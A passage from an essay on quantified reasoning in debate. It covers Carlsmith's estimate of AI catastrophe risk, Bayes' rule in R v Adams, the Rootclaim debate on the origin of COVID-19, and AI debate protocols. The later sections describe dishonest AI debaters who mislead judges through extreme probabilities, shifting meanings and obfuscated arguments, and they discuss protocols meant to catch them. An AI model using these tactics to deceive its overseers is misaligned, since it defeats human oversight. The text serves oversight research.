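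In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Changing only the fifth step, from 40% to 78%, would double the product. So would raising the first five steps to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, which moves no step by more than 11 points. A judge might regard each of those changes as a minor difference of opinion.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares argues that the form of Carlsmith's argument made his answer too low. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain avoid extreme numbers, so their estimate for each step tends to be around 50%. With n steps, the answer then drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. They add that people don't really assume the earlier steps are true when they estimate the later ones, and forget other routes to the same outcome.

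Estimating a step's probability without assuming the earlier steps are true is a serious mistake when one hidden cause affects every step. Soares's example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. If Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, getting through the early stages was a sign that he would get through the later ones too.

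Suppose a candidate must survive six stages. He is equally likely to be a strong campaigner, who has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, who has a 10% chance. Before the race, his chance of surviving any one stage, taken alone, is 50%, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%. But surviving a stage is evidence that he is strong, so his chance of surviving each later stage, given that he survived the earlier ones, rises to 82% for the second, 89% for the third, and close to 90% for the rest. Multiplying these by the 50% for the first stage gives the correct answer of 27%, about 17 times as high.

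Carlsmith's remedy is to make the hidden cause a separate step. The tree would then branch first on whether the candidate is strong, and the 90% and 10% would apply to separate branches. In a debate, however, somebody has to think of the hidden cause, and the debater who wants a low total has an incentive not to mention it.

It is hard to tell how far the fallacy explains Carlsmith's 5%. His report lists the same biases, and he tried to guard against them with a three-step version, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%. If he had been drifting towards 50% at each step, the shorter tree should have given a much higher total. However, he deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Soares's own answers did depend on the number of steps. He got 77% with three and 69% with six, even though he was watching for the effect.

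Carlsmith also replies that some claims do require many things to happen. The probability that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and a forecaster who uses a shorter tree that leaves out some of these steps may miss this. But *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that breaking a question down dogmatically, at the expense of simplicity, can produce worse conclusions than unaided judgement. There is no correct number of steps for organisers to write into the rules.

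Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe, such as people building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. But he doubts that such scenarios account for most of the risk, since nearly every story of catastrophe he knows of includes most of his steps.

The better defence of the tree is that it shows where two people disagree. Carlsmith offered his numbers mainly for "facilitating productive disagreement", and comparing them with Soares's does this well. Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's. On a log scale, the third and fifth steps account for nearly two thirds of that gap, while the first, on when the technology will arrive, accounts for about a tenth.

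This gives them something specific to argue about. On the fifth step, Carlsmith expects a disaster short of catastrophe to provoke a strong response, citing how countries reacted to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares expects governments to fail to act on the warning, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. He also argues that few systems will be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, so such a warning may never come. Carlsmith was sympathetic to that point and said he was considering a higher figure for the step.

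Soares himself points out a weakness in the comparison. He was thinking of a broader class of dangerous AI systems than Carlsmith defined, so part of a disagreement about one step may show up in the numbers for another. Debaters need to agree on what each step means before they compare numbers.

### Trees for both conclusions

A debate rule could let each side submit its own tree. The judge might then notice a route in one tree that the other leaves out. But each debater will choose the structure that helps its case. If every step has a probability of 50%, an outcome that requires six steps has a probability of 1.6%, while an outcome that any one of six independent events would cause has a probability of 98%. The judge would have to choose between the structures by impression. The rule also loses the main benefit of the exchange between Carlsmith and Soares, who put numbers on the same steps,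 unless each debater fills in the opponent's tree as well.

A stricter rule makes each side build a tree for the opposite conclusion too. The rule has to exclude mirror images, which reuse the steps of the first tree and subtract each probability from 100%. Carlsmith published a positive version of his argument, in which humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of his six steps fails. He turned the 65% for the first step into 35%, the 80% for the second into 20%, and so on, and the total came to about 95%. The totals for a tree and its mirror image always add up to 100%, however bad the estimates are, so comparing them can't reveal errors in the estimates.

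Soares wants a tree that lists the conditions for survival. He suggests that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the danger seriously. Only to illustrate the form, he gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold, which makes the 22.5% a lower bound on survival, just as his own 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe.

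If one debater submitted both trees, the results would add up to about 28%. This is consistent, because the remaining 72% could belong to routes that neither tree includes, but it means that either result may understate the probability of its conclusion. Rescaling the two results to add up to 100% would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe from 5% to 19%, which would be justified only if the missing routes divided between the two conclusions in the same proportion as the listed ones. A sum above 100% is always a contradiction, because the two conclusions can't both be true. If each tree must also include a branch for "any other route", a sum below 100% is a contradiction too.

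The bank example shows how this can catch a padded tree. The debater who split the release of the payment into four steps got a 6.6% chance of a loss. The same debater must also build a tree for the bank avoiding a loss, which includes a path where the payment is fraudulent but the bank stops it. If the debater uses the correct 50% for the chance that the bank stops a fraudulent payment, the second tree gives 90%. The two results add up to 96.6%, and the debater has to explain the missing 3.4 points. Claiming that the bank stops 68% of such frauds would close the gap, but the bank's records can refute that claim.

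Two probabilities can add up to 100% and both be wrong. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students, asking half for the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay and half for the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. But the experts' 14% for death in hospital was already higher than the published frequency, so the students' 21% was further off. Even on simple yes-or-no questions, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that some pairs of complementary judgements added up to more than 100% and others to less.

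A debater who builds both trees can also adjust them until the sum comes out right. To prevent this, the organisers could have two copies of the same AI model each build one tree without seeing the other's numbers. The sum will then probably be somewhat off even if the debater is honest, because the models that Filbry and colleagues tested often contradicted themselves across separate chats when they had nothing to gain. The organisers could therefore ignore small discrepancies and require the debater to explain any large enough to change the decision.

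## Explicit probabilities in court and in a public debate

People have argued with explicit priors and likelihood ratios before real judges at least twice. The first was an English rape case in the 1990s, in which a defence expert taught the jury Bayes' rule. The second was a public debate on the origin of COVID-19, in which each side staked $100,000.

### The DNA match in R v Adams

A jury convicted Denis Adams of rape in January 1995. The prosecution relied on a DNA match and said only 1 man in 200 million would match by chance. Almost all the other evidence favored Adams. The victim had described a man aged 20 to 25, and Adams was 37. She didn't pick him out of a line-up and told the court he didn't resemble her attacker. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi, which the prosecution didn't challenge.

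According to Balding (1997), in *Probable cause?*, the defence feared that the DNA figure would overwhelm the rest of the evidence. It therefore called the statistician Peter Donnelly to show the jury how to put a number on every item and combine them. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, give these illustrative figures, with the defence's estimate of 1 in 20 million for the DNA:

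| Entry | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Effect on the odds of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | 1 to 200,000 |
| Victim's failure to identify him | 10% | 90% | divide by 9 |
| Alibi | 25% | 50% | divide by 2 |
| DNA match | 100% | 1 in 20 million | multiply by 20 million |
| Posterior | | | 5.6 to 1 |

Odds of 5.6 to 1 are a probability of 85%, which many jurors would consider too low for a conviction. The probability would be 98% with the prosecution's DNA figure and 36% with 1 in 2 million, the defence's lowest estimate of the strength of the match. Balding reports that the defence suggested final odds as low as 3 to 1, so the jury may have heard slightly different numbers.

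The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in April 1996 because the trial judge had summed up the evidence about Bayes' rule incorrectly. It also attacked the method itself, but these remarks did not bind later courts because the prosecution had accepted the method at trial, as the Open University notes, and nobody had argued the point on appeal.

At the retrial the prosecution did object, but the judge allowed the evidence. This time the defence, after consulting the prosecution, gave the jurors a form with blanks for their own probabilities, and the court handed out calculators. The second jury also convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal dismissed his second appeal on 16 October 1997, according to LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997), a solicitors' association's note on the case. The law reports published the ruling in 1998.

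Neither verdict shows whether the formula helped. English jurors deliberate in secret, so nobody knows whether they used the forms or what they wrote on them.

### Why the Court of Appeal rejected the formula

In the first ruling, the court objected partly on principle. It held that jurors should reach a verdict "by the joint application of their individual common sense and knowledge of the world", and that applying a formula to each item of evidence separately would intrude on that task.

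The court also had a practical objection, which *Regina v Adams* quotes at length. Two jurors may agree about how strong a piece of evidence is and still choose different numbers for it. They could settle the difference only by taking an average, which would represent neither juror's view. The court thought it even less likely that twelve people could apply Bayes' rule together.

Suppose two jurors both consider the victim's evidence fairly strong, but one divides the odds by 9 and the other by 3. With the other figures unchanged, the first arrives at 85% and the second at 94%. Jurors who never mention a number could disagree just as much, but they would have no way of noticing it. An AI debate with a single judge avoids having to reconcile twelve opinions, though the judge's choice between 3 and 9 is just as arbitrary.

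In its second, harsher ruling, the court called such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment" and held that, in a case like this one, experts should not encourage jurors to put numbers on non-scientific evidence. But in Adams's case, the scientific evidence was the larger source of uncertainty. The two non-scientific items together changed the odds by a factor of 18, while estimates for the DNA match varied by a factor of 100.

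When Bayes' rule is kept out of court, jurors can still commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which the rule was meant to prevent. This is the mistake, made in the Collins trial, of treating the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the probability that he is innocent given the evidence. Aitken and Taroni illustrate it with a town of 20,000 men, 200 of them miners. One miner has committed a crime and left a trace that all the miners carry. Only 1% of the innocent men carry the trace, but a man who carries it is one of 200 who do, so he has a 0.5% chance of being the culprit.

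In July 1996 the same court explained this fallacy in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, a case about a different Adams, and said that the significance of a DNA match depends critically on what else is known about the suspect. Bayes' rule expresses that dependence exactly, but after the Adams rulings jurors have to judge it intuitively. In the usual compromise, which Lund and Iyer criticise, the expert supplies only the likelihood ratio. Mortera and Dawid (2008) explain in *Probability and evidence* that the expert does so because the prior may reasonably differ from one juror to another.

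### Finkelstein and Fairley against Tribe

American lawyers had argued about this a generation earlier. In a 1970 *Harvard Law Review* article, the law professor Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley proposed explaining Bayes' rule to juries. Maths on Trial (2012), a blog about mathematics in court, describes their example. Someone has killed a woman with a knife and left her body in a ditch. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and the knife carries a palm print similar to his.

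Suppose one person in a thousand has a print like that. A juror who put the probability of the boyfriend's guilt at 25% before hearing about the print should raise it to 99.7%, and one who started at 1% should raise it to 91%. Without the calculation, the second juror might treat the print as a minor detail because it would also match thousands of other people in a large city.

Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, replied in 1971. According to Thompson and Schumann (1987), the two sides disagreed about how people would err: Finkelstein and Fairley expected jurors to make too little use of statistics, while Tribe expected statistics to have an exaggerated effect. Tribe wrote of the "overbearing impressiveness" of numbers, which tend to dwarf other evidence. LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013) repeats the phrase.

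*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) begins with the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French army captain accused of writing a document that had reached the Germans. One prosecution witness found four coincidences among the first and last letters of 13 repeated words. He gave each a probability of 0.2 and multiplied to get 0.0016. But any of the 26 letters could have produced a coincidence, and the chance of at least four was about 79% (Tribe gives roughly 70%). Dreyfus's lawyer and the government's commissioner both said they had understood none of the mathematics. This is a bad sign for debate, because an opponent has to follow a calculation to expose the mistake in it.

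Tribe also draws on the California Supreme Court's reasons for overturning Malcolm Collins's conviction. Besides finding the frequencies unsupported, the court worried that their product left out the possibility that the witnesses were mistaken or lying, or that the robbers were in disguise. The jury had no figures for these possibilities, so it might leave them out of its calculation.

Another of Tribe's objections concerns the presumption of innocence. Maths on Trial's *Laurence Tribe* (2012) quotes him as saying that the method forces jurors to state a probability of guilt near the start of the trial, perhaps before they have heard the most important evidence. Adams's prior of 1 to 200,000 partly addresses this objection, because it makes him no more likely to be guilty than any other man in the area. But a juror who followed Finkelstein and Fairley could start with a prior of 25% based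 on the quarrel.

Tribe's broadest argument is that the misuse a method invites counts against using it. I think that is right, but it doesn't settle whether the method should have been used in Adams. The jury was going to hear one enormous number anyway. Donnelly's calculation gave the alibi and the victim's evidence a definite weight against that number, whereas without numbers of their own they might have had hardly any. Tribe's argument is stronger when neither side starts with a statistic, as in much of the COVID-19 debate.

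### The Rootclaim debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, which applies Bayes' rule to disputed public questions. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, and Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, accepted the bet on COVID-19. Wilf argued that the virus had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, while Miller argued that it had passed naturally from animals to people, most likely at Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Market. Scott Alexander, who earned $1,000 for holding the stakes, reviewed the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

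The debaters agreed on two judges and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The debate took about 15 hours over three sessions. In each session, both sides presented their arguments, then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The first session covered the early cases. The second covered the genetics of the virus, with the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin standing in for Wilf. The third covered how to combine the evidence.

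Each judge could choose a side or declare a draw, and both chose Miller's side. They published long written decisions that included Bayesian calculations, but neither judge let his calculation decide the verdict. Stansifer doubted that the method was appropriate and attempted it because he had criticised Rootclaim's calculation at length. Van Treuren weighed the evidence both intuitively and by calculation, and was relieved when the results agreed. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because intuition still determines which evidence goes in and what value it gets.

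The verdicts were therefore holistic judgements by two people with scientific training, not tests of mechanical combination. They may also reflect the debaters' skill. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any objection, and Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller knew far more about the subject. Wilf now wants debates to be in writing, where quick recall would matter less.

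### Where the numbers diverged

The four analyses can be compared when they are laid out the same way. Each first estimates how often the institute would leak a virus that causes such a pandemic. The second step concerns a 2018 grant proposal to modify bat coronaviruses.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Wilf | Van Treuren | Stansifer | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute has a leak in a given year | 15% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
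| It was doing the proposed research | 40% | 50% | 6% | 40% |
| It had an unpublished virus close to the pandemic one | 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| It used that virus and the work succeeded | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| The leak caused a pandemic, first seen in Wuhan | 40% | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| One such pandemic every | 83 years | 80,000 years | 17,000 years | 380 million years |

Stansifer didn't divide his estimate into exactly these steps, so two of his figures (6% and 10%) are approximate. He later thought 50% was too high for the third step.

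The estimates for a natural pandemic that starts at the Huanan market were one every 8,900 years for Wilf, 17,000 for van Treuren, 32,000 for Stansifer and 1,700 for Miller. These also depend on a reference class. Wilf compared Wuhan's population with that of all East Asian cities and gave it 1.5% of natural outbreaks, while Miller compared it with cities in southern China and gave it 3%. Still, the natural estimates differ by at most a factor of 19, compared with more than 4 million for the leak estimates. Most of the gap between the leak estimates comes from the steps about the unpublished virus, on which nobody had direct records.

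The prior odds in the next table are the leak estimate divided by the natural-origin estimate. Values above 1 favour a leak over a natural origin. The furin cleavage site is a part of the virus that helps it infect human airway cells.

| Entry | Wilf | Van Treuren | Stansifer | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 107 | 0.21 | 1.9 | 0.0000044 |
| Chance that a leak would first show up at the market | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
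| Other evidence on the market, its animals and the earliest strains | 330 | 1 | 1 | 0.000015 |
| Furin cleavage site | 363 | 4.3 | 20 | 0.004 |
| Everything else | 8.4 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Final odds | 11 million to 1 for a leak | 280 to 1 for natural | 1,300 to 1 for natural | 3 × 10²⁰ to 1 for natural |

Wilf and Miller offered several sets of figures, and Miller revised some of his after the debate, so their columns in the table give only one version of their views. The table still shows where they disagreed. They argued most about the market, but their estimates of the chance that a leak would first show up there differ by a factor of only 1,000. Their prior odds differ by a factor of 24 million, and their figures for the other evidence on the market, its animals and the earliest strains differ by a factor of 22 million in total.

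The market matters much more in the judges' estimates. If each judge had accepted Wilf's 10% probability that a leak would first show up there, van Treuren's final odds would have been 1.1 to 1 for a natural origin and Stansifer's 1.3 to 1. Wilf later wrote that the case for a natural origin rested on this evidence alone. He was nearly right by the judges' own figures, although Stansifer's total left out a factor of 15 for a natural origin, based on the pattern of samples inside the market.

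The judges' figures for the unpublished virus differ by a factor of 50 in one direction, and their figures for "everything else" differ by a factor of 50 in the other. These differences roughly cancel, and the judges' totals differ by a factor of less than 5. An organiser who compared only the final odds would have thought the judges largely agreed.

### Cautious ratios against extreme ones

Wilf complained that he had lost the debate because he was cautious. He believed he could have argued that the furin cleavage site had only a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he used a ratio of about 20 in case his reasoning was wrong. Miller gave a leak only a 1-in-10,000 chance of first showing up at the market. Wilf thought the judges had taken both numbers at face value and concluded that Miller's evidence was stronger.

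Changing one likelihood ratio would have reversed the result of Stansifer's calculation. He used a ratio of 20 in favor of a leak for the furin cleavage site. If he had accepted a million, his final odds would have changed from 1,300 to 1 for a natural origin to 38 to 1 for a leak. But the judges say their calculations were secondary, so this doesn't show that Wilf would have won.

Wilf argues that, as a general rule, odds as extreme as 10,000 to 1 are rarely justified outside well-understood fields, because the chance of a mistake in the argument behind them is greater than 1 in 10,000. Alexander partly agrees, but objects that nobody knows how far to reduce the odds, and that small allowances for error also multiply. If someone lists 100 disasters that could stop the sun from rising tomorrow and cautiously gives each a 1% chance, the combined estimate is only a 37% chance that the sun will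 rise.

Astral Codex Ten also describes how Alexander adjusted his own estimate. He started with a ratio of 10,000 for the market, then divided it by 4 because a natural outbreak in Wuhan could also have started elsewhere, and by 5 because Wilf was so sure the ratio was wrong. An opponent can dispute the first adjustment by counting the other places that sold wildlife. The second depends only on how confident Wilf seemed, which a dishonest debater can easily fake.

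Wilf had specific objections to the 1 in 10,000 as well. Miller had based it on the share of Wuhan's residents who sold goods at the market, but Wilf argued that a busy seafood market is a more likely place for an early cluster than the average location. He also said that treating 1 in 10,000 as a likelihood ratio left out half the calculation, because a natural outbreak might not start at the market either. If a natural outbreak had a 3% chance of starting there, the ratio would be 300, not 10,000. The judges included this second probability in their priors, but they put it at 40% and 20%, far above Wilf's figure.

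His most useful suggestion for a ledger is to treat extreme ratios on opposite sides as a warning sign. If one item favours a leak by 10,000 to 1 and another favours a natural origin by 10,000 to 1, one of them is misleading by a huge factor whichever hypothesis is true. Correctly calculated evidence favours a false hypothesis by a ratio of R or more with a probability of at most 1/R, and a mistake in the ledger is often more likely than that. But this limit applies to a single item chosen in advance. Alexander points out that a virus with fifty notable features should have about one that looks like a 1-in-50 coincidence.

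### Miller's joke and the final spread

Miller also showed a slide that multiplied about twenty stages and gave odds of roughly 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 against a leak. Alexander criticised it as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. One part of the calculation assumed that scientists had a 1-in-10 chance of choosing one unusual feature of the furin cleavage site and a 1-in-20 chance of adding another, for a combined chance of 1 in 200. But scientists who choose one odd feature may be more likely to choose a second, perhaps because they are deliberately testing unusual designs. If half of those who choose the first also add the second, the combined chance is 1 in 20. Miller has since said that he may also have double-counted the difficulty of keeping a leak secret.

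But Miller had not meant the total seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander explains that Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak to show what happens without an allowance for human error. Miller's slide mocked that number by going further in the other direction. Alexander later replaced Wilf's figures with more cautious ones at Wilf's request, but kept Miller's original ones because Miller hadn't asked him to change them. Alexander apologised for making one debater look reasonable and the other absurd.

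These are the final odds in Alexander's comparison, which includes his own estimate and one by Daniel Filan, who also watched the debate:

| Person | Final odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a leak |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 for natural |
| Filan | 25 to 1 for natural |
| Van Treuren | 300 to 1 for natural |
| Stansifer | 1,300 to 1 for natural |
| Miller | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for natural |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, mostly because Miller gave his as a joke. Without his, the highest and lowest differ by a factor of about 600,000, and without Wilf's as well, by about 80. Multiplying the odds by 80 is enough to raise a probability from 10% to 90%. The spread shows how sensitive the formula is to its inputs. Because nobody knows for certain where the virus came from, it can't show which of the six was most accurate, or whether any of them would have done better without numbers.

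Alexander concluded that the method doesn't work, because there is too much evidence and it is too hard to quantify. His own calculation at first contained errors and gave 99.999% for a natural origin. He planned to ignore that result and keep his estimate of about 90%. The corrected calculation gave 95%, and he considered its closeness to his estimate a coincidence.

He also gave the best defence of the method, which is that ordinary reasoning may be no better. If one person is 99% sure of a leak and another is 99% sure of a natural origin, their odds differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, and neither can say which piece of evidence accounts for the difference. With explicit numbers, Wilf and the judges can at least see that they disagree about the unpublished virus.

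Alexander suggested that Wilf test the method by training five people and seeing whether they independently reach similar answers. Wilf doubted that this would persuade a wide audience. The exercise would be a good test of consistency, but five people with the same teacher could share the same mistakes. Results on questions with known answers would be better evidence, but Rootclaim has few that outsiders accept. Its list of successes begins with an analysis of a chemical attack in Syria, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the report that supposedly confirmed the analysis has links to Rootclaim, and Western governments still reject its conclusion.

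### Later calculations

The disagreement continued after the debate. The economist Andrew Levin multiplied four ratios and got 14,900 to 1 in favour of a leak. He gave 2.3 for the outbreak starting in China, 20 for it starting in Wuhan, 27 for the pattern of early cases with no known link to the market, and 12 for the pattern of cases among the market's vendors. If these are all likelihood ratios, someone whose prior odds of a leak were 1 to 1,000 would end with odds of about 15 to 1 in favour of one.

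Levin's last two ratios together favour a leak by 324 to 1, whereas the judges had treated the first cases at the market as their strongest evidence for a natural origin. The judges asked how likely the first known cases were to be at the market, while Levin asked how likely the detailed pattern of cases was once the outbreak had started in Wuhan. The figures are therefore not direct opposites, but two descriptions of the same early outbreak still led to ratios that favoured different origins.

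The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed Levin's paper in February 2025, in Statistical Modeling's *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*. Asked whether it should convince a sensible person, he said he didn't know and had not studied the biological details. He thought the priors were less of a problem than the likelihoods, because someone has to decide what counts as data, and because "lab leak" and "natural origin" each cover many scenarios with different likelihoods.

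Michael Weissman, a physicist whose own Bayesian analysis favours a leak, agreed with Gelman about the scenarios. He separates natural outbreaks at the market from natural outbreaks elsewhere, and leaks of modified viruses from leaks of unmodified ones. He added that Levin's paper tests only the market version of a natural origin. Evidence that the outbreak didn't start at the market therefore wouldn't rule out other natural origins, so 14,900 can't be taken as the odds against all natural origins.

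Weissman also criticised using a map of early cases as evidence that the outbreak began at the market. He argues that if it did, people with no known link to the market must have caught the virus through people with a link, so they should live further away on average. On the map they live closer, which suggests to him that doctors were more likely to find cases near the market. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that vendors could have infected people in nearby restaurants, while customers from distant parts of the city carried the virus home. The map is less probable under a market origin if the virus spreads as Weissman assumes, but not if it spreads as Alexander describes.

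Another dispute on Gelman's blog concerns restriction sites, places where laboratory enzymes can cut a genome. Weissman says that only about 1 in 600 natural coronaviruses has a pattern of these sites like the one in the pandemic virus. He left the pattern out of his calculation until drafts of the 2018 grant proposal turned out to describe a similar design. A critic replied that natural relatives of the virus have the same sites, and quoted the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric, who had testified that he would not have built a virus that way. Weissman answered that even if the matching sites came from nature, the chance of the full pattern was below 2.8%. That limit is about 17 times 1 in 600, so the likelihood ratio could be up to 17 times smaller, depending on which natural virus the calculation starts from.

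## Protocols that penalise wrong probabilities

Miller could show odds of 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 as a joke because the rules of the Rootclaim debate did not penalise wrong numbers. Organisers can score each debater's probability against the answer if somebody will eventually learn it. Otherwise, they can only compare a debater's numbers with each other and ask a person to check a few.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule converts a stated probability and the actual outcome into a reward or penalty. The rule is proper if debaters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is proper. For a debater who believes p and states q, the expected penalty is:

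p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. A debater who believes the probability of fraud is 23% expects a penalty of 0.18 for stating 23% and 0.28 for stating 55%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because the same debater would expect a penalty of 0.35 for stating 23% and only 0.23 for stating 0%.

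Declaring the debater whose probability was closer to the outcome the winner isn't proper either. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an honest debater who says a claim is 98% likely and a dishonest one who says 99.99%. If 98% is right, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They propose training debaters to maximise a logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The dishonest debater then scores 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true but 5.3 less when it is false, which averages out to 0.09 less. Under the Brier score, the honest debater would also do better here, but by only 0.0004, so the logarithmic score is better at discouraging extreme claims.

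These protocols require a known outcome. The bank may learn within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, but nobody has settled the origin of COVID-19. Debate is meant for questions the overseer can't answer. Using the judge's verdict in place of the outcome rewards debaters for predicting the judge. If a judge who neglects base rates calls 90% of payments like this one fraudulent, a debater who states a 23% probability of fraud has an expected penalty of 0.54, while one who states 90% has an expected penalty of 0.09.

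The organisers can still score some entries. They could draw a random honest payment from the records, check whether it came from a new device, and score each debater's percentage against the result. This penalises debaters for inventing frequencies, but not for choosing a bad reference class.

### Cross-examining copies of a debater

When there is no outcome to check against, organisers can at least test whether a debater's statements are consistent. In the format that Barnes and colleagues developed, a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the part of the argument under attack.

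They introduced this to counter loose wording. In one physics debate, a debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the tub overflow. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and air together do not. The debater switched between these two meanings of "the iceberg" to suit each challenge. Once a copy of the debater has chosen a meaning, the opponent can attack the step that fails under it. If different copies choose different meanings, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

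A debater can use the same trick with percentages. Suppose "new device" could mean either a phone the bank has never seen or any device with unfamiliar settings. The first appears in 40% of fraudulent payments and 3% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 13. The second appears in 60% and 12%, a ratio of 5. A debater who takes the 60% from the broad meaning and the 3% from the narrow one gets 20, which is higher than either correct ratio. If separate copies of the debater were each asked what one of the percentages measures, they would have trouble hiding the switch.

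Cross-examination can also reveal that a debater has assumed two pieces of evidence are independent. A debater who multiplies likelihood ratios of 20 and 5 assumes that 0.3% of honest payments show both a new device and an unfamiliar location. If a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the multiplication puts the share at 0.75%, the combined ratio should be 40, not 100.

But a debater who prepares a complete, consistent set of false percentages will pass, and the opponent then needs evidence against one of them. An honest debater may also fail, since language models often contradict themselves across separate conversations. Barnes and colleagues let the questioner ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If 5% of an honest debater's answers are careless, ten questions have a 40% chance of producing at least one bad answer, so it would be fairer to show the judge all ten.

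### Obfuscated arguments

Even when every claim has a fixed meaning, both debaters may know that an argument contains a false claim without knowing which one it is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors can pick a number X and claim separately that there are none below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but if X is well chosen, the honest debater can't tell which, because knowing would help to factor the number.

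A debater can build such an argument for any false conclusion F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as not, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. Splitting each claim in a similar way gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest opponent who can't locate the false one has to call each 99.9% likely to be true.

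A long honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as a flawed one. In both cases, one debater says every step is right, the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. In one set of physics arguments, the largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

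Multiplying the estimates for each step doesn't help, because small differences accumulate. If an argument depends on 100 steps, and each is 99.9% likely given the earlier ones, the conclusion is 90% likely. At 99% per step, it is 37% likely. Few people can tell 99% from 99.9%, and anyone prone to the multiple-stage fallacy will tend to choose the lower figure. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough for a random search to find a mistake, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many mistakes.

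### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol designed to solve this problem. The opponent no longer has to find the mistake, only to be suitably uncertain about where it is. A prover splits up the claim, and an estimator assigns the probabilities. In the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debate runs as follows:

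1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. The prover then splits the claim into sub-claims, using an agreed rule for how their answers determine the answer to the whole claim.
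3. The estimator gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from this distribution picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a yes (1) or no (0) for the claim. The prover earns or loses the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability, depending on whether the prover named the right direction. The estimator's reward is the exact opposite.
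5. The prover chooses one sub-claim. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new number to dispute, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. When a claim is small enough, a human judges it. The prover again names a direction and earns or loses the difference between the human's answer and the estimator's probability.

The reward in step 4 is:

reward = (1/ρ)ᵏ × direction × (result − earlier probability)

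The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number k counts down, reaching 0 when the human decides, so each round is worth ρ times as much as the one before. The value of ρ depends on how sensitive an argument the organisers will allow.

The estimator needs a joint distribution because separate probabilities can't express "one of these is false, but I don't know which". In the RSA example, an estimator who gives each claim 50% and treats them as independent implies a 25% chance that both are true, despite knowing that they can't both be. With ten claims at 90% each, the implied chance that all are true is 35%. The prover could collect a reward for that contradiction even though the estimator was honest about every claim.

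The work required grows quickly with the number of sub-claims, because three sub-claims have 8 combinations of true and false, and 20 have more than a million. In the paper's proof, the bound on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim, so the method is practical only if each claim is split into a few sub-claims. The chain rule doesn't avoid this growth, because in general it requires a separate conditional probability for every combination of earlier answers.

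### How stability limits the errors

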